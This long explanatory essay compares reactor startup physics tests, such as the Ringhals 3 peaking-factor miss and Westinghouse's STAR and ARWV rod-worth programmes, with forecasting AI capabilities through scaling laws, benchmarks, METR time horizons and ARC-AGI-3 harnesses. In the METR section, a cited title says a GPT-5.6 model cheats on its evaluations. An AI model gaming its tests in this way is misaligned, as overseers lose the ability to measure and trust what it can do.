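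The operators reduced the power and repeated the measurements until the peaking factor was back within the limit. The reactor could not run at full power until some time into the cycle, so the plant missed production goals. Mybeck (2015) investigated the cause in a master's thesis written at the plant, *Investigation of Deviations Between Measured and Calculated Peaking Factors at Ringhals 3*.

Mybeck's map of measured minus calculated values shows that the factor was higher than predicted in the central part of the core, by up to 0.100, and lower around much of the edge, by up to 0.059. The largest difference was at position J-10, in the same assembly that exceeded the limit.

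He compared this map with those from earlier cycles and examined possible causes, including the loading pattern, errors in the burnup, the choice of code and the method that converts detector readings into a power map. He concluded that a large part of the error was a tilt from one side of the core to the other, and that the rest was symmetric, with the same error at matching positions around the core.

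On his map, J-10 and its three mirror-image positions had differences of +0.100, +0.053, +0.040 and +0.010. A symmetric error could explain the average of these, about 0.05. By this rough estimate, the other 0.05 at J-10 comes from the tilt or from something local to that assembly.

Mybeck thought bowed fuel probably caused the tilt. Assemblies are about four metres long and can bend in use, which widens the water gap on one side and narrows it on the other. The extra water slows more neutrons and raises the power of the rods next to it. The MIT group gave a similar explanation for the tilt in the BEAVRS core. A design code that assumes straight assemblies has the wrong geometry for such a core, so this part of the miss counts as a wrong input, though bowing is much harder to measure than boron in graphite.

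Mybeck could reduce the symmetric part by changing the nuclear data library, which is part of the model's physics, and by correcting for errors in the measured thermal power, which is an instrument reading. The designers use recorded power to track burnup, so an error in it gives the code the wrong composition for the used fuel. The improvement from the library is hard to isolate because the two versions of the assembly code he used, CASMO-4 and CASMO-5, came with different libraries, and some of the gain could have come from the newer code.

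So all three kinds of error may have contributed to a single miss. Mybeck did not claim a full explanation, and he recommended looking for further causes of the symmetric part. For the next loading, he advised spreading the fresh fuel evenly through the core. Fresh assemblies tend to produce the most power, so grouping them leaves less margin for an unexpected tilt.

### What zero-power tests cannot reveal

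The problem at Ringhals appeared after the reactor had passed through zero power and almost every stage above it. The critical boron concentration is not a good way to detect this kind of fault, because it may hardly change when some power moves from the edge of the core to the centre. Rod worths are more sensitive to such a shift, but they cover whole banks, and the excess at Ringhals was largest in a single assembly.

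A flux map at zero power might have shown some of the tilt, as the BEAVRS measurements did. It could not have shown whether the reactor would meet its limit, because heat and xenon both change the flux pattern as power rises. An error in the measured thermal power is even harder to find at zero power, because there is almost no heat to measure.

The same peaking factor also matters far more at high power. Suppose the hottest channel takes up 1.6 times the average heat. At 5% power, it takes up 8% of what an average channel does at full power, and an error of 0.1 in the factor adds half a percentage point. At 97% power, it takes up 155%, and the same error adds almost ten percentage points.

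Rancho Seco had a milder version of the same problem. After the zero-power tests, one assembly's power relative to the average was outside its criterion at 40%, 75% and 92.6% of full power. The NRC accepted this because the highest local power in that assembly, which matters more for the fuel, was well within its limit.

HTTR was designed for 30 MW, but one code's results for its power coefficient, the change in reactivity as power rises, agreed well with measurements only below 10 MW. At 20 MW, operators found that the steel plate supporting the core was hotter than expected and would exceed its 470°C limit at full power. Engineers looked for the cause, re-evaluated the limit and raised it to 530°C. Raising a limit after such a measurement is reasonable only if the new limit is based on what the plate can withstand.

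## Replacing rod worth measurements with the record of past predictions

Operators at some nuclear plants no longer measure rod worth after refuelling. The plants' owners argued that the predictions had been right so often, on such similar cores, that another measurement would add very little, and the NRC agreed. Westinghouse developed the programme that lets them skip the measurement, Startup Test Activity Reduction (STAR), for a group of plant owners and described it in report WCAP-16011. The NRC's *Transmittal of Reports WCAP-16011-P, Rev 00 & WCAP-16011* (2003) dates the report to March 2003, and the NRC approved it on 14 January 2005.

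The approval covered ten PWRs designed by Combustion Engineering, an American reactor maker, including the two at Calvert Cliffs. It did not cover the three reactors at Palo Verde in Arizona, a later design by the same company. In 2013 their owner applied to use the programme in a *License Amendment Request for Adoption of TSTF-486 and TSTF-406*. The supporting report, Westinghouse's *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station STAR Program Implementation Report* (2013), goes through the original argument and the NRC staff's findings one core error at a time.

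### What the operators stopped measuring

STAR drops the hot zero power measurements of rod worth and the isothermal temperature coefficient. At Palo Verde, it also drops some boron measurements that the staff made only to support the rod worth test.

The operators still time the rod drops and measure the critical boron concentration. They still compare readings from detectors in symmetric positions, map the power distribution between 40% and 80% power and again above 90%, and check the reactivity change between zero and full power.

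The programme adds checks to make up for the lost measurements. Operators look at how each rod falls as well as how long it takes, because a rod properly attached to its drive slows near the bottom and rebounds in a recognisable way. They calculate the moderator coefficient at zero power from the prediction and the measured boron concentration, then measure the isothermal coefficient directly at intermediate or full power.

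Westinghouse justifies the change by arguing that other checks serve each purpose of the dropped tests at least as well. It also argues that the predictions are about as accurate as the measurements, as long as the core resembles those used to test the code, and that the safety analysis leaves enough room for the known errors in the predictions.

### Which cores qualify

The plant's staff must show before every startup that the new core qualifies. If it doesn't, they go back to measuring. The conditions cover five areas: core design, fabrication, refuelling, startup testing and the age of the control rods. Westinghouse keeps most of the exact wording confidential, but the main requirements are clear from the rest of its report:

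- The core, the control rods, the design code and the startup procedures must not differ significantly from those of earlier cycles in which the plant did measure.
- The designers must have tested the code on similar cores and fuel, and must apply the resulting bias and uncertainty to the new predictions.
- The designers must check the new predictions against either an earlier cycle's measurements or a second, independently qualified code.
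- The control rods must be of a type that the evaluation covered, and within their permitted life.

Under one public numerical limit, designers may apply an earlier cycle's measurement to a new core only if the ratio of water to fuel metal has changed by no more than 2%. Palo Verde was testing eight assemblies of a new fuel with thinner rods, 0.374 inches across instead of 0.382. This reduces each rod's cross-section by about 4%, and Westinghouse concluded that the first full use of the new fuel would exceed the limit. For that cycle, the designers would have to compare their predictions with those of a second code.

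That alternative is weaker than a measurement because both codes could start from the same wrong description of the core, as they did at HTTR.

The limit on rod types is stricter. Palo Verde's older control rods had boron carbide wrapped in steel felt at their tips, and its newer ones have a silver alloy there. Westinghouse evaluated only the newer type, so a core with any of the older rods would need a new evaluation.

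### Which errors the dropped test would have caught

To show that the plants would lose little by dropping the tests, Westinghouse listed 19 ways a core might differ from what the safety analysis assumes. Its specialists rated each test and inspection as good, fair or poor at detecting each difference. They based the ratings partly on their judgement and partly on a search of event reports held by the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body.

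The table covers 12 of the 19 errors. The case counts come from the NRC staff's 2005 evaluation, and the third column is based on Westinghouse's description of what a rod worth measurement can detect.

| Error | Recorded cases and how staff found them | Could the rod worth test catch it? | Main checks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod worth calculated wrongly | None | Yes, if the error is large | Checks on the design calculation |
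| Power distribution calculated wrongly | 1, by detectors at power | Possibly | Flux symmetry and power maps |
| Control rod in the wrong place | None | Possibly | Visual check of rod positions |
| Control rod not attached to its drive | 8: four by flux symmetry tests at zero power, two by detectors at power, two by position indicators | Probably | The way the rod falls; flux symmetry at power |
| Absorber lost from a control rod | 4: two by inspection, two by moving or inserting rods | Only a large loss | Inspection and limits on rod life |
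| "Finger" broken off a control rod | 4: two by inspection, one by a power map, one by moving rods | Unlikely | Inspection and rod movement |
| Bent or cracked control rod | 12: ten by inspection, two by moving or inserting rods | No | Inspection and drop times |
| Fuel made wrongly | 14: eight at the factory, three on arrival, three by power maps | Possibly | Factory and arrival checks; power maps |
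| Fuel in the wrong place | 5: one by quality checks, four by detectors at power | Unlikely | Check of the loaded core; flux symmetry |
| Burnable absorber lost from the fuel | None | Possibly | Power maps and boron concentration |
| Bent or damaged fuel | 8: three by drop times, five by moving, dropping or inspecting rods | No | Drop times and rod movement |
| Deposits on the fuel | 5, by flux maps at power | Unlikely | Flux maps and coolant monitoring |

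Two of the other seven errors add one case each, and quality checks caught both. That makes 63 cases, leaving aside the moderator coefficient. Measuring bank worth revealed none of them. In seven cases, detectors found fuel assemblies that were made wrongly or put in the wrong place only once the reactor was at power. If those plants ran the usual zero-power tests first, the tests missed the fault. This record is better evidence than the ratings because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what a test should detect.

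The case for replacing rod worth measurements is weakest for a control rod that has come loose from its drive, because such a rod stays in the core when the operators think they have withdrawn it. Four of the eight recorded cases were found in symmetry tests at zero power. One version of that test compares the worths of individual rods in matching positions, so it is itself a rod worth measurement. STAR instead compares detector readings at power, which would reveal the fault later. Westinghouse therefore added the closer look at rod drops. Operators drop the rods before the reactor goes critical, so this check could find a loose rod earlier than the old test did.

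A misplaced control rod is harder to detect without measuring rod worth. Power maps can't show the error because operators make them with the rods almost fully withdrawn, and rod worth was the only startup measurement it might have affected. Under STAR, the plant relies on someone visually checking each rod's position during refuelling. The NRC staff found no recorded case of a misplaced rod and accepted this check. The error is probably rare, and most rods are alike, so swapping two would usually change little. But with no recorded cases, nobody can say how well the visual check works compared with the measurement.

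To catch mistakes in the rod worth calculation itself, STAR replaces the measurement only with more checks on the calculation. The staff accepted this too, because their search had found no such mistakes and they expected the conditions on core design to reveal any that affected rod worth.

The search could only find what people had reported. Westinghouse left out its own and the plant owners' internal records of errors because it reasoned that most would be too small to matter or that staff had corrected them before startup testing began. The count might therefore have missed errors like the one Westinghouse found in its own predictions after the 1978 rod exchange trial at Kewaunee.

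### What changed at Palo Verde

At most Combustion Engineering plants, the control rods stay in the fuel during a refuelling, and workers move and inspect them there. At Palo Verde, they stay attached to their drives inside the structure above the core. Once workers have installed a rod correctly, it can't end up in another position, and they can see whether it is still attached. Westinghouse therefore left out the closer examination of rod drops.

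The same arrangement makes the rods harder to inspect. At other plants, inspection had found most of the bent rods and half of the absorber losses. For those two errors, Westinghouse claimed only that STAR would be at least as good as Palo Verde's existing tests, which is a lower standard than working as well there as at the original plants. A plant where inspection is difficult has more reason to measure rod worth. In the programme's favour, the newer rods resist cracking better, and a worth measurement would probably miss the loss of absorber from a single finger.

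Westinghouse also updated the event search to cover the years since about 2002. Across the old and new searches, it found three problems with rod worth predictions and none with predictions of the temperature coefficients. In one case, a rod worth measurement revealed that the code and the test had for many cycles used different positions for a fully inserted rod.

Westinghouse argues that STAR would have dealt with this, because the designers would have included the long-standing difference in their bias. But the test was using the wrong position, so that bias would have corrected the predictions to match faulty past measurements.

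### The moderator coefficient and the 2007 notices

Dropping the temperature coefficient measurement also affected the operating rules attached to each plant's licence, which require operators, before raising power, to verify that the moderator coefficient is below its upper limit. In July, the NRC's *Notice of Opportunity To Comment on Model Safety Evaluation* (2007) proposed standard wording for the change. In September, the NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specification Improvement* (2007) gave plants a revised version to use in their applications.

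Under the new wording, operators may adjust the predicted coefficient for the measured critical boron concentration. In an invented example, the designers predict +3.0 pcm/°F at 1,500 ppm, and each additional 10 ppm of boron raises the coefficient by 0.1 pcm/°F. If the operators measure 1,540 ppm, they adjust the coefficient to +3.4 pcm/°F and compare that with the limit.

The adjustment corrects for an unexpected amount of boron, but not for an error in how the code treats warming water or fuel. With the same invented figures, a typical boron error of 20 ppm changes the coefficient by only 0.2 pcm/°F. Several codes missed the BEAVRS coefficient by about 1 pcm/°F, and most of an error that large would remain after the adjustment.

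The NRC therefore requires a later check. Plants already measured the coefficient early in the cycle, at around 40 effective full power days (the energy the core would produce in 40 days at full power), to make sure it was not too negative. A plant that uses the adjusted prediction must also check this measurement against the upper limit, within seven effective full power days of reaching that point. By then the core has been producing power for weeks, and the coefficient is usually least negative at the start of the cycle, so operators have to calculate its starting value from the later measurement.

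The NRC staff's reasoning in the notices is mostly legal. The NRC's regulations do not list specific tests that a plant must run after a refuelling, and the rule on design control allows owners to verify a design by review, alternative calculations or testing. The staff accepted the later check because it was consistent with WCAP-16011, which the NRC had already approved. They also repeated the main restriction, that the methods apply only to cores "well characterized by an existing database" and to the plants that took part in the programme's development.

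The 2005 evaluation gives the physical argument. The event reports contained many cases, 30 by Westinghouse's count, in which a moderator coefficient was outside its limits. The plants had corrected every one without violating their licences. These cases are a weaker reason to keep measuring than they seem, because the staff found no discrepancies in the calculated coefficients. If the calculations were right, they would have shown that the coefficients were outside their limits, as the measurements did. The later search found only one more case.

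The only set of comments on the notice came from the owners' groups that had proposed the change. All seven comments concerned wording, such as a misspelled word and an attachment missing from a list, so the consultation did little to test the argument.

### Alternate Rod Worth Verification

Westinghouse later extended the idea to a wider range of PWRs. *Alternate Rod Worth Verification (ARWV)* describes the method, which Westinghouse developed with an owners' group in 2018 and 2019 and delivered to its first American customer in 2019–2020. Before the shutdown, analysts compare the new core's predicted rod worths with statistics from past measurements. During refuelling, staff review their observations of the core as built. If everything meets the conditions, operators start the reactor as they would mid-cycle. For each plant, Westinghouse also compares how well the old and new programmes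 can find safety-significant problems.

The method can also delay the first power map to 50% of full power. ISO's test programme permits this too, but a plant that has skipped the rod measurements may then have no direct measurement of its power distribution before that point.

Westinghouse claims that since the mid-1990s its advanced methods have supported over 400 successful startups in six countries, with more than 3,000 bank measurements. Westinghouse's product comparison, *Reload Physics Test Program Optimization*, attributes the same figures to the dynamic method of measuring rod worth, so these startups did include rod measurements. According to that comparison, Westinghouse had delivered ARWV itself to two utilities.

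The figures are still relevant, since ARWV depends on a record of comparisons between prediction and measurement, but they don't show whether plants that skipped the test missed anything. The 3,000 measurements are also not independent, because they average seven or eight per startup, and banks in the same core share a design code, a detector and a reactivity computer. Westinghouse does not define "successful", which might mean only that the plant completed its tests.

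The NRC has not given ARWV the general approval it gave STAR. Westinghouse says a typical American plant can adopt ARWV under 10 CFR 50.59, a rule that lets owners make some changes without a licence amendment. Westinghouse also says ARWV is not a direct extension of STAR. STAR's 2005 approval is therefore a precedent for the idea, but not evidence that the NRC has reviewed the newer method's statistics.

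### Is the record enough?

The most obvious benefit of dropping the measurement is time. Westinghouse says it saves six to eight hours compared with a typical set of low-power tests, during which the plant can't produce electricity. But the company also sells a method that measures rods while the reactor is still subcritical and takes an hour or less, so skipping the measurement saves very little time compared with that method. Subcritical measurement has had problems too. Westinghouse's Palo Verde report mentions an error in processing the detector signals that affected rod worth results over several cycles at numerous plants.

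The safety argument for skipping the test is better. A test that almost never finds a fault but sometimes causes one may make the plant less safe. To measure rod worth, operators at Palo Verde suspended some of the normal limits and temporarily modified the control and protection systems. Westinghouse found that tests involving rod worth and the reactivity computer continued to cause operating problems and delays.

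The test is more informative about large faults than small ones. Suppose the predicted and measured worths of a bank each have a standard deviation of 5%, and the plant allows them to differ by up to 15%, as Kewaunee did. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the test would flag a bank that had lost 10% of its worth only about one time in four, and one that had lost 30% about 98% of the time.

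So the measurement is a poor check for small errors, which the safety analysis already allows for, and a good check for large ones. Large errors are also the ones that a record of past predictions is least able to rule out. Suppose all 400 startups had been free of serious rod worth errors, which Westinghouse does not claim. The highest error rate p that would still have a 5% chance of producing such a run is given by:

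(1 − p)^400 = 0.05

This gives p = 0.75%, or about one startup in 130. Even that figure is valid only if the next core comes from the same population as the first 400. It does not apply to a core with a new absorber or a new type of fuel, and surprises such as the weak rods at Superphénix came from unfamiliar designs.

The conditions in STAR and ARWV are meant to send a changed core back to the full set of tests, but they work only when someone knows about the change. A new fuel diameter appears on the drawings. An unmeasured impurity or a rod in the wrong place does not, so the paperwork would still show that the core qualified.

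The rod worth record also stops growing when plants stop measuring, because operators can't infer rod worth from normal running. Palo Verde's owner still compares its code with operating data, and STAR still requires boron and temperature coefficient measurements, but neither supplies new rod worth measurements. As fuel designs and codes change, the old measurements become less relevant. An owner could reduce this problem by measuring rod worth every few cycles, even when the core qualifies for an exemption.

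ISO (2018) advises considering more testing when a reload departs from past experience, which is consistent with the same limits. However, the standard does not cover rod drop times or the visual check of fuel loading. A plant that stops measuring rod worth relies more heavily on those two checks, so it needs requirements for them from another source.

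## Predicting an AI model's capabilities before it is trained

The largest AI training runs are too expensive to repeat with different settings. Developers therefore train many small models first, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate to the large model. This formula, called a scaling law, is the closest thing in AI to a reactor's design code.

### Loss, benchmarks and scaling laws

A language model takes text and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. During training, software adjusts the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually follow in a very large collection of text. The training loss measures how well this has worked, and is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about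 5%, and a loss of 1.5 to about 22%.

Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Researchers measure its capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They often call these downstream tasks because they test the model on them only after training.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The simplest scaling law relates it to the loss:

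L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

Here C is the compute, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to the small runs. Some loss, c, would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The other term shrinks by the same factor each time compute grows tenfold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. So 10^(−b) is 0.8, which makes b about 0.097, and it follows that a is 2 and c is 1. For a run 10,000 times larger than the third one, the compute is 10⁶ units and the formula gives:

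L = 2 × 0.8⁶ + 1 ≈ 1.52

Suppose a slightly bad setting had left the third run at 2.29 instead of 2.28. The same steps would give 1.61, so an error of 0.01 in one small run shifts the prediction by about 0.08. That error matters because, by the first formula, a model could reach 1.61 with about a fifth of the compute. Developers reduce the problem by fitting many more than three runs.

Small runs often use bad hyperparameters, the settings chosen for training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They varied hyperparameters including the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. With 4 random combinations per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw one that extrapolated badly, and they got an accurate one only with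 256.

In their measurements, only 7.9% of the hyperparameter combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, so four random tries would find a good one about 28% of the time. At 134 million parameters the share was 28.1%, and four tries would succeed about 73% of the time. This suggests that a researcher who tunes all sizes equally lightly will make the small models look worse than they should, which bends the fitted curve.

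Mistakes in small-scale work have affected real models. The two best-known early studies disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that both should grow at the same rate. According to Lourie and colleagues, developers who followed the first result trained their models on too little data. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that mainly affect small models, such as how to count parameters and how to tune.

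### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

The best-known demonstration of a scaling law is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI staff predicted its final loss without using any partial results from the run. They fitted the formula above to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The report calls the prediction highly accurate and plots GPT-4's loss against the fitted curve, but gives no figure for the error.

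The staff also predicted part of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a benchmark that asks for short Python functions. They registered these predictions before training finished, using only information from before it started. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups, according to how well smaller models did on them. They then used this formula:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

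The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are fitted constants. This time the small models used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored below the prediction.

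The dates make this good evidence, since nobody could have adjusted the formula to GPT-4's results. But the test excluded the hardest problems, which small models solve so rarely that researchers cannot measure a pass rate to extrapolate from. Leaving them out was consistent with ISO's conditions for a reactor startup test, which require an accurate prediction. However, these are also the problems on which a larger model is most likely to show a new ability. OpenAI also gives no tolerance for any of the predictions, so "very accurate" is its own judgement of the result.

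The report also includes a task on which extrapolation would have failed, Hindsight Neglect, in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains how the prompt can mislead a model. The prompt first gives examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The model must then judge a bet whose outcome went against the odds, for instance one with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50, which the player lost. That bet was worth $85 on average, so the right answer is yes, but a model that has learned the wrong pattern from the examples will answer no.

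Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse on this task, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. GPT-4 reversed the pattern, so anyone who had extended the trend would have predicted the wrong direction. OpenAI presents the task as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict and does not claim to have foreseen the reversal.

OpenAI planned to register predictions for more capabilities before future large runs, and hoped this would become a common goal. Since then, developers have published more about their methods than about predictions made in advance. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta measured the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions and fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the score. In remarks transcribed by Lockwood in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff discussing GPT-4.5 still described the loss as predictable. But they said that a lower loss makes a model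 more intelligent in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways", which is too vague to use for calculating a score.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes internal forecasts of its future models' results. In 2026 it showed those forecasts to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to a German version of METR's report posted by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Babcock & Wilcox's reactor data were also confidential, but the NRC published its own findings on the company's accuracy.

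### Why the loss does not determine the score

One reason is that many benchmarks give no credit for partial success. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the task 3% of the time. At 80% per step it completes 11%, at 90% it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. The underlying skill rises steadily, but the score stays near zero and then jumps. Scoring the individual steps would reveal the improvement earlier.

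*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) explains that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. In an invented example, a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the three wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 40% but one wrong answer 45%, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model did. To predict the score, a researcher would also have to predict how the remaining probability divides among the wrong answers.

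Tasks also differ in how they respond to a lower loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study's data on 46 benchmarks. They looked for scores that followed a simple curve:

y = a·e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score and x is a measure of the loss on text outside the training data. Only 18 of the 46 benchmarks, or 39%, improved in this smooth and predictable way. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

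The results even depended on which text was used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a benchmark of questions about short passages, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4 when the loss was measured on web text, but more slowly when it was measured on computer code.

The 39% is not a fixed property of language models. On one benchmark of yes-or-no questions, a trend that was missing from one study appeared in another that covered a wider range of losses, so some of the irregular results may come from too little data. Performance on Commonsense QA scaled smoothly in one study but irregularly in another, which used a version with fewer answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques may improve it. Their result still means a developer has to show that performance on a benchmark scales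 predictably before relying on a prediction of it.

The third difficulty is that training continues after the main run, and a scaling law for the main run doesn't cover this later training. In post-training, developers might teach the model to follow instructions, or use reinforcement learning, in which software rewards correct answers. Post-training mattered little for GPT-4's exam results, since OpenAI found that the model scored about equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after it. It matters much more now, because reinforcement learning has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

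*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that the best models of a given size reach after post-training. For models with 13 billion parameters, that score rose between the earliest and latest models in the data from 3% to 94% on a set of hard mathematics problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. A formula based on size alone would have missed both increases.

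### How large the errors are

*Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested whether compute alone could predict a model's benchmark score. The researchers trained two series of models on the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on some benchmarks, so compute alone was not enough to predict a score. Average loss was not enough either, because models with similar losses could have quite different scores.

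Their remedy was to give more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular ability. In a worked puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, for example, the words that require the reader to keep track of the balls get a high weight. A small program learns the weights, and the weighted loss S then gives the predicted score A:

A = γ + (1 − γ)/(1 + e^(−α(S − β)))

In this formula, γ is the score from pure guessing, and α and β are fitted constants. The researchers fitted the method to smaller public models and tested it on larger ones, such as Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

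| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Average loss of all tokens | Loss on correct answers, as for Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.0 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

For scale, GPT-4 scored 16.4 points higher than its predecessor GPT-3.5 on MMLU. The typical error is almost as large as that gap with the average loss, and about a quarter of it with the weighted loss. The last column is probably unfair to Meta's method, because a developer would normally use it within one family of models, and this test mixed several.

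The weighted method is limited for predictions before training because it needs the losses of the model whose score it predicts. Somebody has to train that model first or predict its weighted losses separately. Ge and colleagues also used the method to follow two series of their own models during training. After they included early versions of both series in the fit, the typical error fell to about one percentage point.

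Zhang and colleagues predicted a boundary instead of a single score, so they did not need any model's loss. They collected results for about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks and drew an S-shaped curve against compute so that 98% of the models would score below it. They then checked whether the curve held for models released in the following months. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the 98% target. On the mathematics benchmark, too many new models scored above the curve.

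Those two percentage points measure the error in the share of models that fell below the line, not how close any model's score came to it. The test is fairly easy to pass, since a flat line that ignored compute missed its target share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve. The researchers also tested the curve only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered. It gives a developer a reasonable idea of what a compute budget can achieve, but it has not passed a test like GPT-4's, which required extrapolating across a factor of 1,000 in compute.

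The errors are larger when the benchmark is new. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, asked GPT-5 to predict the scores of GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o from a written description of each test. For results published in 2025, its predictions were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 points for guessing the average score every time. In a small trial on some of the same descriptions, seven doctoral students were off by 19.6 points. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two related tests would be harder. That may help researchers decide what to build, but it does not give them a predicted score to check a model against.

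### One model or the whole industry

A scaling law starts from a developer's recipe for a particular model. Other forecasts extend a trend across many developers' models, most often the trend in METR's time horizon. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Transformer explains in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that the 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the best models doubled about every four months.

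METR sometimes uses the trend as an expected value. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and called the result "on-trend". The top of that range is 4.7 times the bottom, which is about nine months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR therefore could not have detected from this comparison that a model was a few months ahead of the trend.

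A reactor engineer could make the same kind of forecast by plotting the boron concentrations of a plant's last ten cores and extending the line. The forecast might be close, but it would not account for the new core's enrichment or absorbers, so a miss would be only weak evidence of a loading error. Surveys such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts when AI will reach certain abilities, have the same limitation when used to check a single model.

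Trends can also change speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Extending the earlier trend for a year would have underestimated progress by nearly a year's worth at the old rate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR warns that the earlier rate may have been unusually low, and that its measure covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

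The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that extending the METR trend greatly overstates what AI can do on actual research work at OpenAI and Google. He says the companies' own data show a growing gap between the trend and AI's performance on that work.

METR's newest results partly support him. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, the trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them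 useful, Newsroom America reports. The trend may therefore be a good forecast for coding tasks and a poor one for research that depends on judgement.

### When the score depends on how it is measured

A prediction can be checked only against a measurement that means the same thing to everyone. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple video games, shows how easily a measurement can fail to meet this condition. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. An AI model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what the model can remember.

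In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the game record once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest part instead of deleting it, as the company's own products do. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

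ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer designed for the model. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

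| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

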